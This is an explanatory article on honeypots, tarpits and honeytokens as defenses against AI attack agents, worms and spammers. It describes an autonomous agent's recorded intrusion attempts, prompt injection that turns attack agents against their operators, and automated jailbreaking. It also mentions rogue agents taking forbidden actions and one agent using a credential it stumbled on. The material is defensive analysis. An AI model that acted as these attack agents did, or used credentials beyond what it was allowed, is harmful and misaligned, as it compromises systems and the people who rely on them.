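# Honeypots and tarpits as defenses against autonomous malicious agents

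## What honeypots and tarpits are, and the attackers they now face

A honeypot is a decoy computer system, service or account that nobody has a legitimate reason to use and that its owner watches for visitors. A tarpit is a service that answers slowly, or never finishes answering, to use up an attacker's time, connections or money. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, traces honeypots back to at least the 1980s. Tarpits came into use around 2000. Defenders built both against worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next), spammers and human intruders. Criminals and states now also run intrusions in which a large language model picks the targets, writes the commands and reads the results, and it is unclear how much of what defenders learned from earlier attackers still applies. Even so, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure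 Security Agency (CISA) issued its first guidance on decoys in September 2026. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) describes it as advice to operators of critical infrastructure on detecting and distracting intruders cheaply.

### Honeypots, honeytokens and tarpits

Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, defined a honeypot as a resource whose "value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". A company's real web server receives many harmless requests for every hostile one, and someone has to tell them apart. A honeypot has no legitimate use, so any request it receives is probably a scan, an attack or a mistake. To illustrate the difference, Spitzner compared ten alerts a day with 10,000. Honeypots still produce false alarms when a legitimate user or program contacts them by mistake. They also can't detect an intruder who goes straight to the real database and never touches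 the decoy.

A low-interaction honeypot imitates a few of a service's responses. Honeyd, an open-source program by Niels Provos, answers connections to unused addresses on a network. Someone who connects to its fake file server gets a login prompt. Honeyd records the password and the commands that follow, and returns an error message for anything its script doesn't cover. Because no operating system runs behind the prompt, an attacker has little to break into, but a skilled one can easily tell the service is fake.

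A high-interaction honeypot gives attackers a working system. Spitzner's example is a honeynet, in which real computers run real software behind a gateway that lets attackers in and restricts what they can send out. Such a network can record methods that nobody anticipated. For instance, one honeynet caught back-door commands sent over an obscure protocol for voice traffic. But an attacker who gets around the gateway's restrictions can use the machines to attack others. Much of the research that Bridges and colleagues survey tries to avoid this trade-off by using a language model to generate the decoy's replies.

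A honeytoken, or canary, applies the same idea to a piece of data. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked the real access key, then replaced the key on the page with a fake one. Reading the page triggers nothing, but if a client presents the fake key, the gateway in front of the service recognizes it and blocks that client for 15 minutes. Other clients are unaffected.

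The best-known tarpit, LaBrea, held a worm's connections open by signalling that it had no room to receive data. Ghifiardi built a form better suited to agents, a fake interface that answers with endless pointers to further pages. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, simply delay each deceptive answer by two to four seconds. Such delays take up the attacker's time. Endless pages can also cost the attacker money, because companies that sell access to language models charge by the token (a word or a fragment of one) that the model reads or writes. Bridges and colleagues call running up that bill a denial-of-wallet attack.

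### What a decoy is for

The most modest goal is to detect that somebody is inside. A defender may also want to delay the attacker by using up its time or budget, or to divert it from the real target to a decoy. Roh and colleagues built an unusually complete diversion. Once a client touches a lure, a router sends its later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where a working exploit can succeed without affecting the original. Another goal is intelligence, a record of the attacker's tools and methods, which is what honeynets do best. A decoy can also strike back. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind automated attacks, describes a defense called Mantis whose active mode leads an attacking agent to compromise the attacker's own machine.

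Spitzner also mentions deterrence. Attackers who know that a network contains decoys, but not which machines they are, may go elsewhere, or they may stay and check every machine before risking a valuable secret technique on it, which delays them.

A decoy that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the others. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores delay and diversion separately. It measures delay as the share of an agent's actions that the decoy absorbs, and diversion as the share that stays inside the decoy after the agent first enters it. A decoy that absorbs half of all actions delays the attack, but the other half may be enough to break into the real target. Similarly, a decoy can detect an attacker without adding protection. In Ghifiardi's main experiment, the fake key exposed the attacker almost every time, but it prevented no theft that hardening (removing the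 real weakness, here the leaked key) had not already prevented.

### How an attack agent works, and where a defender can reach it

An attack agent is a language model plus a harness. The model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness is ordinary software that supplies the goal, a set of tools such as a terminal and a web client, and a loop. In each round:

1. The model writes a tool call, for example a request for a certain page on the target.
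2. The harness executes the call.
3. The target's response comes back, and the harness adds it to the context, the running record that the model reads.
4. The model reads the longer record and writes the next call.

The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the harness hits a limit on calls, tokens or time. Wang and colleagues write one round of the exchange with their decoy as $h_{t+1} = h_t \parallel (a_t, o_t)$, which appends the latest action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$ to the history $h_t$.

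Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the logs of a real attack agent after the agent exposed its operator's files by starting a file server in the wrong directory. The operator had combined the model DeepSeek with a harness called Hermes Agent and sent it orders over Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA (a search engine for internet-connected systems) and scanned them. The one vulnerable server lacked the settings the attack needed. The agent noted that the number of exploitable servers was "probably 0", dropped Langflow, compared ten product families and chose n8n, a popular automation tool. It probed about 40 of the 25,209 Chinese installations and found three running vulnerable versions.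 Only one of the three had suitable web forms, and all of its forms required a login, so the agent scanned more than 50 other servers in parallel, again without success. The logs contain no instruction from the operator after the initial task.

A worm written to exploit the Langflow flaw would have kept trying that flaw. None of these autonomous attempts achieved a full compromise, though Unit 42 thought they came close. The same operator, working by hand, stole data from three organizations.

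Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the agent's planning, memory, tools and stopping rule. The defender chooses the observation $o_t$, which could be a false page, a planted key, a long pause or an endless list. Agents interest people who build decoys because each of these observations enters the record from which the model produces its next action.

An agent has some information before it contacts a target. Its model has knowledge from training, and the agent in the Unit 42 case had collected addresses from FOFA and attack code from GitHub before it sent its victims anything. But an outside agent mostly has to query a particular server to learn its current state, including its files, accounts and passwords.

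The defender can also put a sentence into $o_t$ that addresses the model directly. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is possible because a model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text in its context. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warns companies about attackers who hide prompts in emails, invoices or customer tickets to trick a company's own AI tools into unauthorized actions. Defenders can hide such text in a decoy. According to *Say Shibboleth*, two groups introduced this defense independently in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov used it to make attacking agents reveal themselves, and Pasquini and colleagues, who built Mantis, used it to make the agents sabotage their own attack. The same paper notes that developers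 increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions. Ghifiardi left prompt injection out so that the defense would not depend on how a particular model handles stray instructions.

An agent that reads everything the target returns may also notice the trap. According to *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), an older tool that runs a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy once it has selected it, while an agent can use signs of deception to reconsider whether to spend more of its budget on the machine.

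### Hacking agents, scam agents and rogue agents

Hacking agents carry out intrusions for criminals or states. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in the United States involving such software. The best-known example of this software is the ARTEX framework. CISA judges that these frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques or the flaws they target. If so, decoys that imitate familiar weaknesses still roughly match what attackers look for.

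A scam agent defrauds people by conversing with them, so a decoy has to pass for a person. Bridges and colleagues mention chatbots that researchers built to waste the time of email and phone scammers. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) documents some of the methods a scam agent could use, such as writing polished phishing messages and creating fraudulent identities in bulk. In those cases, human crews use AI as a tool, and it does not run the whole fraud by itself.

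Rogue agents are AI agents that take harmful or forbidden actions while working on a legitimate task, without a criminal directing them or their operator asking for those actions. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* also distinguishes "mindless, reward-hacking bots" (reward hacking means chasing a measured score at the expense of the intended task) from human hackers with new tools. The defender against a rogue agent is often its operator, who owns the harness and the logs and can switch the agent off.

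Whether an alert is a false alarm can depend on what a company allows its agents to do. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there and lost its access. Ghifiardi counts this as a false alarm, but a company that forbids its agents to use credentials they come across would probably count it as a correct detection.

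| Attacker | Adapts to what it meets | Works in parallel | Cost of one more attempt | What makes it stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No, the code is fixed | Yes, from every infected machine | Almost nothing | A timeout in the code |
| Human intruder | Yes | On a few targets at most | Hours of skilled work | Fatigue, boredom, fear of arrest |
| Hacking agent | Yes, within minutes | Yes, in as many copies as the operator can pay for | Often a few dollars | A limit on calls, tokens or time |
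| Scam agent | Yes, to each reply | Yes, across many conversations | The model's fee for a few messages | The operator's rule for dropping a victim |
| Rogue agent | Yes | In as many copies as its operator runs | Part of the operator's normal bill | The end of its task or budget |

The cost of an attack matters most for tarpits. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) puts an automated attempt at a few dollars and concludes that every exposed system becomes worth testing. Cheaper attempts should bring more attackers to decoys, which helps detection, but attackers also lose less money on each wasted attempt.

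How much delay an attacker can absorb depends on their profit margin. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* reports a test in which Anthropic ran the model GPT-5 against 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) for about $3,476. The agents found two previously unknown flaws worth about $3,694 in simulated profit, so an extra eight cents per contract would have wiped out the gain. The test is limited evidence, since GPT-5 is now an old model and nobody was trying to slow the agents down. Some attackers also avoid paying for their models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation in which stolen keys covered the cost of the models that searched for more keys.

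A tarpit can tire a human attacker, but an agent continues until it reaches its limit. If the operator runs fifty copies of the agent, a trap that holds one leaves the other forty-nine working.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours without needing an operator to troubleshoot. An accurate alert that someone read the next morning would have come too late to prevent the theft. The FBI therefore advises organizations to automate the first containment steps, such as revoking a compromised credential, and have staff review them afterwards.

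Bridges and colleagues think that agents may be the best match for decoys whose replies come from a language model, since simple scripts do not justify the expense and skilled humans see through the imitation. This 2025 view was largely a prediction, because the tests available then consisted mostly of crude automated traffic and small studies with human users. The evidence has to show, separately for hacking, scam and rogue agents, which goals a decoy can still achieve (detecting, delaying, diverting, gathering intelligence, striking back).

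## What theory predicts about delay and alarms

Simple arithmetic can roughly estimate how much a decoy will slow an attacker, how many of its alarms will be real, and how many decoys would deter an attacker. Inputs without a named source are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. The formulas are more useful than the results because each formula relies on an assumption that may not hold for an AI agent.

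### Delay

Suppose an attacker probes targets one after another. A normal probe takes $t$ seconds, and a share $f$ of the targets are tarpits that hold the connection for $H$ seconds. The average probe then takes $(1-f)t + fH$ seconds. Dividing by $t$ gives the slowdown:

$$(1-f) + \frac{fH}{t}$$

If 1% of targets are tarpits, a normal probe takes one second and a tarpit holds a connection for an hour, the attack takes about 37 times as long as it would without tarpits. Nearly all of that time comes from the hold time $H$, which the attacker can cut by disconnecting sooner. With a 30-second timeout, the attack takes only 1.29 times as long, and even a network made up entirely of tarpits could slow it only by a factor of 30.

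Parallel connections don't change this ratio, but they can let an attacker maintain its probing rate with few extra resources. Sustaining 100 probes a second takes about 100 open connections without the tarpits and about 3,700 with them, of which 3,600 are stuck at any moment. A waiting connection uses little more than some memory, so the delay has little effect on a scanner built to handle thousands at once. A program with a fixed pool of 100 threads, however, would have 97 of them stuck.

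An attack agent uses both time and model fees, but a delay can use up its time without adding to the fees, because the harness does not need to call the language model while a tool waits for a reply. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for exploitable flaws in mobile software, 500 runs cost $6,973 in model fees, or about $14 each, and lasted 45 minutes on average. The benchmark allowed each run two hours, so an hour-long wait would use half of that time and no tokens.

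Text costs more than silence, because a typical harness sends the whole record back to the model on every call and the operator pays for the same tool output again each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over $N$ calls as

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

where $P$ is the length of the starting prompt and $T$ the average length of a tool's result. With $P$ at 5,000 tokens and $T$ at 2,000, ten calls add up to 140,000 tokens and a hundred calls to 10.4 million. At $5 per million input tokens, which is what *MobileCybench* lists for the model GPT-5.6-Sol, the first costs $0.70 and the second $52. Zhang and colleagues were studying the reverse situation, in which a compromised online service runs up a legitimate agent's bill, but the arithmetic is the same when a decoy supplies the text.

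The formula assumes that the harness keeps all earlier results in full and that the attacker pays full price for them. Discounts for repeated text and shortening old results both lower the bill. On tasks that depended on earlier results, Zhang and colleagues found that agents with compressed histories still succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one model provider and 11 of 12 with another. When the harness deleted the old results, only 2 of 12 succeeded. So an attacker can probably shorten what a decoy returns but can't simply delete it. A spending limit also caps the attacker's loss on each run.

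If a language model writes the decoy's replies, the defender pays for tokens too. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose judging decoys by the ratio of attacker effort to defender resources. They cut their own decoy's use from about 13,100 tokens per session to 4,900, partly by letting ordinary code answer the common commands. They have not yet measured attacker effort. Their proposed score for it adds up time spent, commands issued, return visits and the complexity of uploaded files, but omits the attacker's token bill. An agent that waited for an hour would therefore score high on effort, even though the wait cost its operator almost nothing.

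### Alarms

A single touch of a decoy is enough to set off an alarm. If ten of a million sessions on a company's network belong to attackers, and an attacker touches a decoy 80% of the time, eight attackers set off an alarm. If legitimate users touch a decoy once in a million sessions, they add one false alarm, and 89% of alarms are real. At one touch in 10,000 sessions, they add 100 false alarms, and only about 7% are real. The decoy still catches eight attackers, but someone has to find them among 108 alarms.

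These predictions depend on how rarely legitimate traffic reaches the decoy. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* advises keeping links to a honeypot to a minimum so that normal users are unlikely to find it. That advice suits people, who mostly follow links, but a company's own AI agents may be less predictable. In Ghifiardi's experiment, a legitimate agent picked up a fake key. If such agents accounted for 1% of sessions and one in a hundred of those sessions touched a decoy, they alone would produce 100 false alarms.

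A defender can raise the chance of detection by planting more decoys. If an attacker touches each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of touching at least one of $n$ decoys is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The same formula applies to legitimate users. The table assumes ten attackers, each with a 10% chance of touching any given decoy, and a million legitimate sessions, each with a one-in-a-million chance.

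| Decoys | Chance of catching a given attacker | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.1 | 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 79% | 7.9 | 15 | 35% |
| 30 | 96% | 9.6 | 30 | 24% |

As a defender adds decoys, detection levels off, but false alarms grow in proportion to the number of decoys. Going from 15 decoys to 30 catches fewer than two more attackers and doubles the false alarms. Thirty false alarms in a million sessions may still be tolerable, but the defender should expect each alarm to be slightly weaker evidence of an attacker.

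The formula also assumes that an attacker who has avoided the first ten decoys is just as likely to touch the eleventh. This is wrong if attackers differ in their ability to spot decoys. Suppose half of them recognize this make of decoy and never touch it, while the other half touch each one with a probability of 20%. The average is still 10%, but fifteen decoys now catch 48% of attackers instead of 79%, and no number of decoys can catch more than half. This is a particular concern with AI agents, because many copies of one model are likely to notice the same signs. Fifteen decoys made from a single template may therefore be little more effective than one. Varying the decoys and placing them in different parts of the network makes the formula more accurate.

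*Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a trap for attackers who copy a language model by querying it. It derives that the number of wasted queries grows in proportion to the attacker's budget, while the defender builds the trap only once. This result also assumes that $p$ stays fixed. If an attacker learned from early queries to avoid the trap, $p$ would fall and the defender's advantage would shrink.

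### Deterrence

An attacker who expects decoys may decide that the attack isn't worth trying. Let $q$ be the share of targets that are decoys, $V$ the gain from a real target, $L$ the loss from being caught by a decoy, and $c$ the cost of an attempt. The attacker proceeds if

$$(1-q)V - qL - c > 0$$

and stops once $q$ reaches $(V-c)/(V+L)$. With $V = 100$, $L = 300$ and $c = 5$, that happens at 24% decoys. If being caught costs nothing, so that $L = 0$, it takes 95%.

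Attackers differ widely in what they lose by being caught. A spy service may expose a secret technique that took months to develop, and a criminal working from home may risk arrest. An operator who runs published attack code from a rented server has much less to lose, which puts many automated attacks near the $L = 0$ case. Valuable targets are also hard to protect this way. If $V$ rises to 1,000 and $L$ stays at 300, the threshold rises from 24% to 77%.

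Thin profit margins help the defender. In the smart-contract test that CryptoSlate reported, an extra cost of eight cents per contract would have wiped out the profit. With $L = 0$, a decoy share of about 6% would have done the same, if a decoy cost as much to examine as a real contract.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues use a similar inequality, in which an operation stays attractive while the chance of reaching the asset, times its value, times the attacker's confidence that it is genuine, exceeds the cost. They conclude that deception cannot deter an attacker who values the target almost without limit, and can only delay that attacker and gather intelligence. The inequality also shows why a defender can't maximize both wasted effort and deterrence, since a decoy has to look worth attacking to waste an attacker's resources, while deterrence requires doubt about whether anything on the network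 is real.

When the attacker is an agent, deterrence has to work mainly on its operator. An agent that runs until it hits a token or time limit may never do this calculation, but its operator can review the last campaign's results and decide whether to pay for another. The exception is an agent built to weigh targets itself, like the one in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, which replaces the overall share $q$ with a suspicion score for each machine.

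### Honeypots as signals

In the deterrence formula, the attacker knows only the share of decoys. But the defender can also change how real machines and decoys look. Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, modeled this as a signaling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message about it. The defender knows which machines are honeypots and can disguise a honeypot as a normal machine or the reverse. The attacker sees how a machine looks, forms a belief about whether it is a honeypot, and decides whether to attack, withdraw or test it first. Carroll and Grosu looked for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone and the attacker's beliefs follow from the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

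Honest labels can't be an equilibrium in this game. If attackers trusted them, they would attack the machines marked as normal, and the defender would gain by swapping the labels. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick and colleagues, 2017) reports that Carroll and Grosu found pooling and hybrid equilibria instead. In a pooling equilibrium the defender gives every machine the same label, so the label carries no information. In a hybrid equilibrium the labels reveal part of the truth. Both results assume that disguising a machine doesn't lower the defender's payoff. According to the same survey, Çeker and colleagues assumed that it does, and honest labeling then became stable for some payoffs.

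Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, worked through a simplified version with numbers. Their attacker gains 15 from breaking into a normal machine and loses 22 by attacking a honeypot. Under pooling, the deterrence inequality applies again, so the attacker gives up once honeypots make up more than $15/(15+22)$, about 40.5%, of the network. With the paper's payoffs, the defender's average result per machine jumps from about −4 to about +0.6 as the share of honeypots rises from 40% to 41%.

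That result favors the defender, but it is fragile. At the threshold, the attacker's expected payoff is close to zero whether they attack or not, so, as Pawlick and Zhu point out, someone who wants to do damage could attack anyway and lose almost nothing. A defender who slightly overestimates $L$ would also end up on the wrong side of the jump.

Pawlick and Zhu then gave the attacker an imperfect honeypot detector, which raises a warning for 80% of disguised machines and 50% of honestly presented ones. On a network where half the machines are normal, this lowers the defender's result from 0.5 to about −2, because the honeypots no longer deter every attack. On a network with 60% to 70% normal machines, however, the defender does better when the attacker has the detector. The attacker would otherwise attack everything, but with the detector sometimes holds back, which spares some real machines.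 Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) developed the game further in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* and found that a detector tuned to catch most deception, even if it raises more false warnings, pushes the defender toward honest signals.

Other work drops the assumption that all machines are alike. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld, Lisy and Pibil, 2015) studies a game in which machines differ in importance and the defender chooses how valuable each honeypot appears. In one extension, the attacker can probe machines first, but the results are sometimes wrong. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) adds a maintenance cost for each honeypot and calculates how many a defender should run.

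Defenders can also make ordinary computers look like honeypots to scare attackers away, as Rowe, Custy and Duong suggest in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*. They reason that attackers avoid honeypots because honeypots expose attackers' methods and make a poor base for further attacks. An agent using public tools has few methods to protect, but the disguise might still work if the agent skips suspicious machines to save its budget.

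The hardest assumption to carry over to AI agents is that the players know a lot about each other. In Pawlick and Zhu's game, both sides know the payoffs, the share of honeypots and the detector's error rates. An agent that has just found a server on the internet knows none of these. It can only guess from its training, its instructions and what it has seen in the current run, and the defender doesn't know what it guessed. The games are therefore more useful for predicting which way a change pushes the attacker than for calculating how many honeypots a company should buy.

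### Misleading the attacker's own checks

Attackers can also be wrong about whether an attack has worked. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) analyzes this mistake in automated jailbreaking. One program writes many prompts to get forbidden output from a language model, and a second model, the judge, picks out the replies that look like successes. Because proper verification is slow, the attacker verifies at most $K$ of these candidates in each round.

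Suppose first that the defense blocks what it detects. It misses a share $\beta_D$ of harmful replies and replaces the rest with refusals. The judge recognizes refusals, but overlooks a share $\beta_A$ of real successes. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt would work if the defense let the reply through, and the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-\bigl(1-\beta_D(1-\beta_A)\bigr)^N$$

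The many-decoys formula applies here too, but now it favors the attacker. With $\beta_D$ at 5% and $\beta_A$ at 3%, a hundred attempts give a 99% chance of success. Even if the attempts aren't independent, the chance of success approaches certainty as long as the probability of finding a candidate doesn't approach zero as the search continues.

Now suppose that the defense answers detected prompts with something that sounds cooperative and contains nothing usable, and that the judge accepts a share $\gamma_A$ of these answers. With $\gamma_A$ at 71%, a thousand attempts produce about 49 genuine candidates and 675 fakes, so only one candidate in fifteen is real. In general, an attempt yields a genuine candidate with probability $g = \beta_D(1-\beta_A)$ and a fake with probability $m = (1-\beta_D)\gamma_A$, which makes the genuine share $s = g/(g+m)$. However many prompts the attacker tries,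 the chance that verification turns up a real success stays at or below

$$1-(1-s)^K$$

which is 7% if the attacker verifies one candidate and 29% for five. The limit on $K$ does most of the work. By the same formula, an attacker who can verify fifty candidates has a ceiling of 97%.

Soosahabi and Namsani also tested the method against three attack programs, using 50 forbidden requests each and two fairly weak target models. With blocking, the programs achieved between 3 and 10 real successes in 50. With misdirection, they achieved none in five of the six pairings of program and model, and one in the sixth. Part of the drop occurred because some programs stop at their first apparent success. GPTFuzz, for instance, stopped searching after about 7 rounds instead of 34 to 38, usually because it had counted a fake response as a success.

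An attacker who expects fakes can use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani stress that a stricter judge also rejects more real successes, but in their own figures the attacker still comes out well ahead. Under the strictest voting rule they tried with six judges, $\gamma_A$ falls from 71% to 8% while $\beta_A$ rises only from 3% to 18%. The ceiling rises from 7% to 35% for one verified candidate, and from 29% to 88% for five. When Soosahabi and Namsani warned one attack program about misleading answers and made it confirm each success, it managed 2 real successes in 50, compared with 5 under blocking, but that difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

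Misdirection also gives innocent users who are flagged by mistake a misleading answer instead of a clear refusal. The same detector triggers both responses, so switching to misdirection doesn't change who is flagged. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on these users, and they accept that a plain refusal may sometimes be necessary.

The central assumption is often false for ordinary hacking. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases in which the attacker can verify every attempt easily and directly, such as obtaining a key. An attacker can likewise check a stolen password by trying to log in. A defender can get around this by controlling where the attacker checks. Roh and colleagues do this with their isolated copy, where a test of the exploit confirms the false result. The agent could still repeat the test from another address, because a deployed version of their router would treat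 an attacker who changes identity as a new client.

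## The record against worms, spammers and human intruders

### Worms

Code Red, a worm that spread between Microsoft web servers in the summer of 2001, gave network tarpits their first big test. An infected machine tried one random internet address after another, including many that no computer was using. Liston, in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, recalls that Code Red scanned his network non-stop, while he was using only 20% to 30% of his addresses. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact the rest, so he wrote LaBrea to answer for them. In its developed form it works like this:

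1. The worm sends a packet to an unused address. The local router asks which machine has that address, repeats the question and gets no answer.
2. After a few seconds (three in Liston's example), LaBrea replies with a made-up hardware address, and the router forwards the packet there.
3. The packet is a SYN, a request to open a connection under TCP, the protocol that web and mail traffic use to make sure data arrives. LaBrea accepts with a SYN/ACK and states that it can receive only a few bytes at a time.
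4. The infected machine confirms with an ACK, treats the connection as open and sends the first few bytes of its attack.
5. LaBrea ignores them. The infected machine gets no acknowledgement, so it resends the bytes at growing intervals until its operating system gives up.

LaBrea doesn't need to keep any record of a connection after sending the SYN/ACK, but the infected machine does, so one old computer could tie up many attackers. A later mode reported that it had no room for data and answered the sender's periodic checks, so the connection never timed out.

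Leonard (2001), in *LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, forwarded Liston's first measurements to a mailing list for network operators. An old Pentium computer answering for 50 unused addresses received 54 connections in ten minutes and held them for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds. A scanner running on Linux, which waits much longer than Windows before giving up, stayed connected for 24 minutes and sent only 170 bytes.

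Those 54 connections come to about nine stuck at any moment, which is very little against a worm that ran on hundreds of thousands of machines and made about a hundred attempts in parallel on each. By the slowdown formula, if a normal probe takes one second, tarpits with Liston's average hold time would have to cover about 1% of all internet addresses, or 43 million, to double the worm's search time. Liston measured how long LaBrea held connections but did not measure whether Code Red spread more slowly. The method also relied on Code Red leaving the timeout to Windows.

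By 2004 Liston had stopped hosting LaBrea himself for fear of US copyright law, according to TaoSecurity's *A Different Take on Intrusion Prevention Systems* (2004), though others still distributed it. In March of that year, the Witty worm spread in a way that tarpits could not slow. It used UDP, a protocol that lets a sender transmit data without first opening a connection. Witty sent its whole attack in a single packet and moved on to the next address, so a tarpit had no connection to hold open. The worm infected about 12,000 computers within half an hour, one day after the flaw it used was announced.

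A honeypot can still record a packet like Witty's, and honeypots proved better at identifying worms than tarpits were at slowing them. In 2003 Christian Kreibich and Jon Crowcroft extended Honeyd with a program called Honeycomb, which compared the messages arriving at decoys and extracted the longest run of bytes they had in common. Honeycomb saved that run as a signature, a pattern that other security software can search for in real traffic. In a 24-hour trial on a home cable connection, it produced signatures for Code Red II and for Slammer, another single-packet worm. Both worms were already known, so the trial showed how a honeypot could characterize a new worm, but not that it had caught one. Nepenthes, a later honeypot, imitated known flaws just well enough to make a worm send it a copy of itself. It could collect programs nobody had seen before, as long as they used a flaw it imitated.

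Signatures of this kind work only against worms that send the same bytes every time. Worm writers could defeat them by making each copy encode itself differently.

### Spam

Mail servers pass messages to each other in a short text exchange. The sender gives its name, the return address and the recipient, and waits for a reply after each, so the receiving server can delay a spammer by replying slowly. *Distributed Tarpitting* (2003), by Hunter, Terry and Judge of the Irish internet provider Eircom, describes a system that let several mail servers share information about abusive senders, so that all of them could slow down the same sender.

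The free operating system OpenBSD took this furthest with its program spamd. The firewall redirects connections from blacklisted addresses to spamd, which replies at one byte per second. The OpenBSD developers' slides, *Tarpitting*, report that this was about as effective as the blacklists that mail servers commonly looked up online. So the blacklist kept the spam out, and the slow replies mainly wasted the spammer's time.

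Spammers soon learned to recognize tarpits and disconnect. OpenBSD's *Interpreting the disconnection times* covers about 110,000 blacklisted connections over 36 hours. Many lasted around 400 seconds, the time the full conversation takes at the tarpit's speed, and the longest lasted over an hour. But many others ended after a few seconds. The developers attribute these early disconnections, which had been less common during the tarpit's first year or so, to spammers noticing it. Linux Magazine also reports that bulk mailers recognized tarpits by their slowness and hung up within a couple of seconds.

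This made spamd less effective at wasting spammers' time but more useful as a filter, because a spammer who hangs up hasn't delivered the message. The current OpenBSD manual describes a default that takes advantage of this by answering unknown senders slowly for only the first ten seconds, so that impatient spammers leave and legitimate servers are delayed only briefly.

Greylisting exploits a different shortcut in spam software. When a server receives mail with a new combination of sending machine, return address and recipient, it replies with a temporary error and asks the sender to retry later. Ordinary mail servers keep undelivered messages in a queue and retry. Spam software often went on to the next address instead because, according to Kucherawy and Crocker's *Email Greylisting* (2012), volume matters far more than reliability in spamming. The delay can also give blacklists time to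 add a new spam source before it tries again.

Evan Harris announced greylisting in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003), where he said it was over 97% effective and hard for spammers to adapt to. It held up for a long time. In 2011 John Levine, who writes about email policy, reported in CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works* that about two thirds of new sending addresses never retried successfully. His count covers every new address that contacted his server, so it doesn't directly measure how much spam greylisting stopped.

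In a better test in 2015, described in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues ran eleven samples of real spam malware against a protected server. The samples came from four families that had sent 93% of all spam from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in 2014. Greylisting completely stopped three of the families (Cutwail and two versions of Darkmailer), which together accounted for about 43% of the world's spam. The fourth, Kelihos, waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, which is the default waiting period in popular greylisting software. It still got through when the researchers raised the period to six hours.

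Pagani and colleagues also tested nolisting, in which a domain lists a dead machine as its main mail server and a working one as its backup. Kelihos tried only the dead server and failed. Cutwail went straight to the backup, and Darkmailer tried both in the proper order. Twelve years after Harris's announcement, each family could get past only one of the two defenses. A spammer loses little when one message fails, which probably explains why so few adapted fully.

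Greylisting also delays legitimate mail. Kucherawy and Crocker note that some popular mail servers wait an hour or more before retrying and that a few never retry. On the university server that Pagani and colleagues examined, only half of the greylisted messages that were eventually delivered arrived within ten minutes, although some of these messages may have been spam. When they set the waiting period to six hours, AOL's mail service stopped retrying after about half an hour. They recommend a very short waiting period, because a long one hurts ordinary senders and does not stop spam software that retries.

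Spam traps apply the honeypot principle to email. OpenBSD added them to spamd in 2005. An administrator picks addresses that never receive legitimate mail. When a machine writes to one of them, spamd blacklists it for 24 hours and sends it replies at one byte per second. According to *Beating'em up some more*, a guide to spamd, the traps work because spammers rarely check whether the addresses they write to are real.

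The best figures come from the University of Alberta, which handled about a million mail connections a day. According to OpenBSD's *Impact*, the university's greylist normally collected 50,000 to 70,000 new entries every four hours. Well-chosen traps and the slow greeting together cut this to between 10,000 and 15,000, and spamd as a whole reduced the mail the university had to process by 60%. The slides don't separate the effect of the traps from that of the greeting. Unlike most honeypots, spam traps also didn't need anyone to read their alarms, because one contact led directly to a block.

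### Human intruders

A human intruder can change plans, so a fixed trick is less likely to keep working. The best evidence on people comes from red-teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their own networks. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot in which one team of three attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

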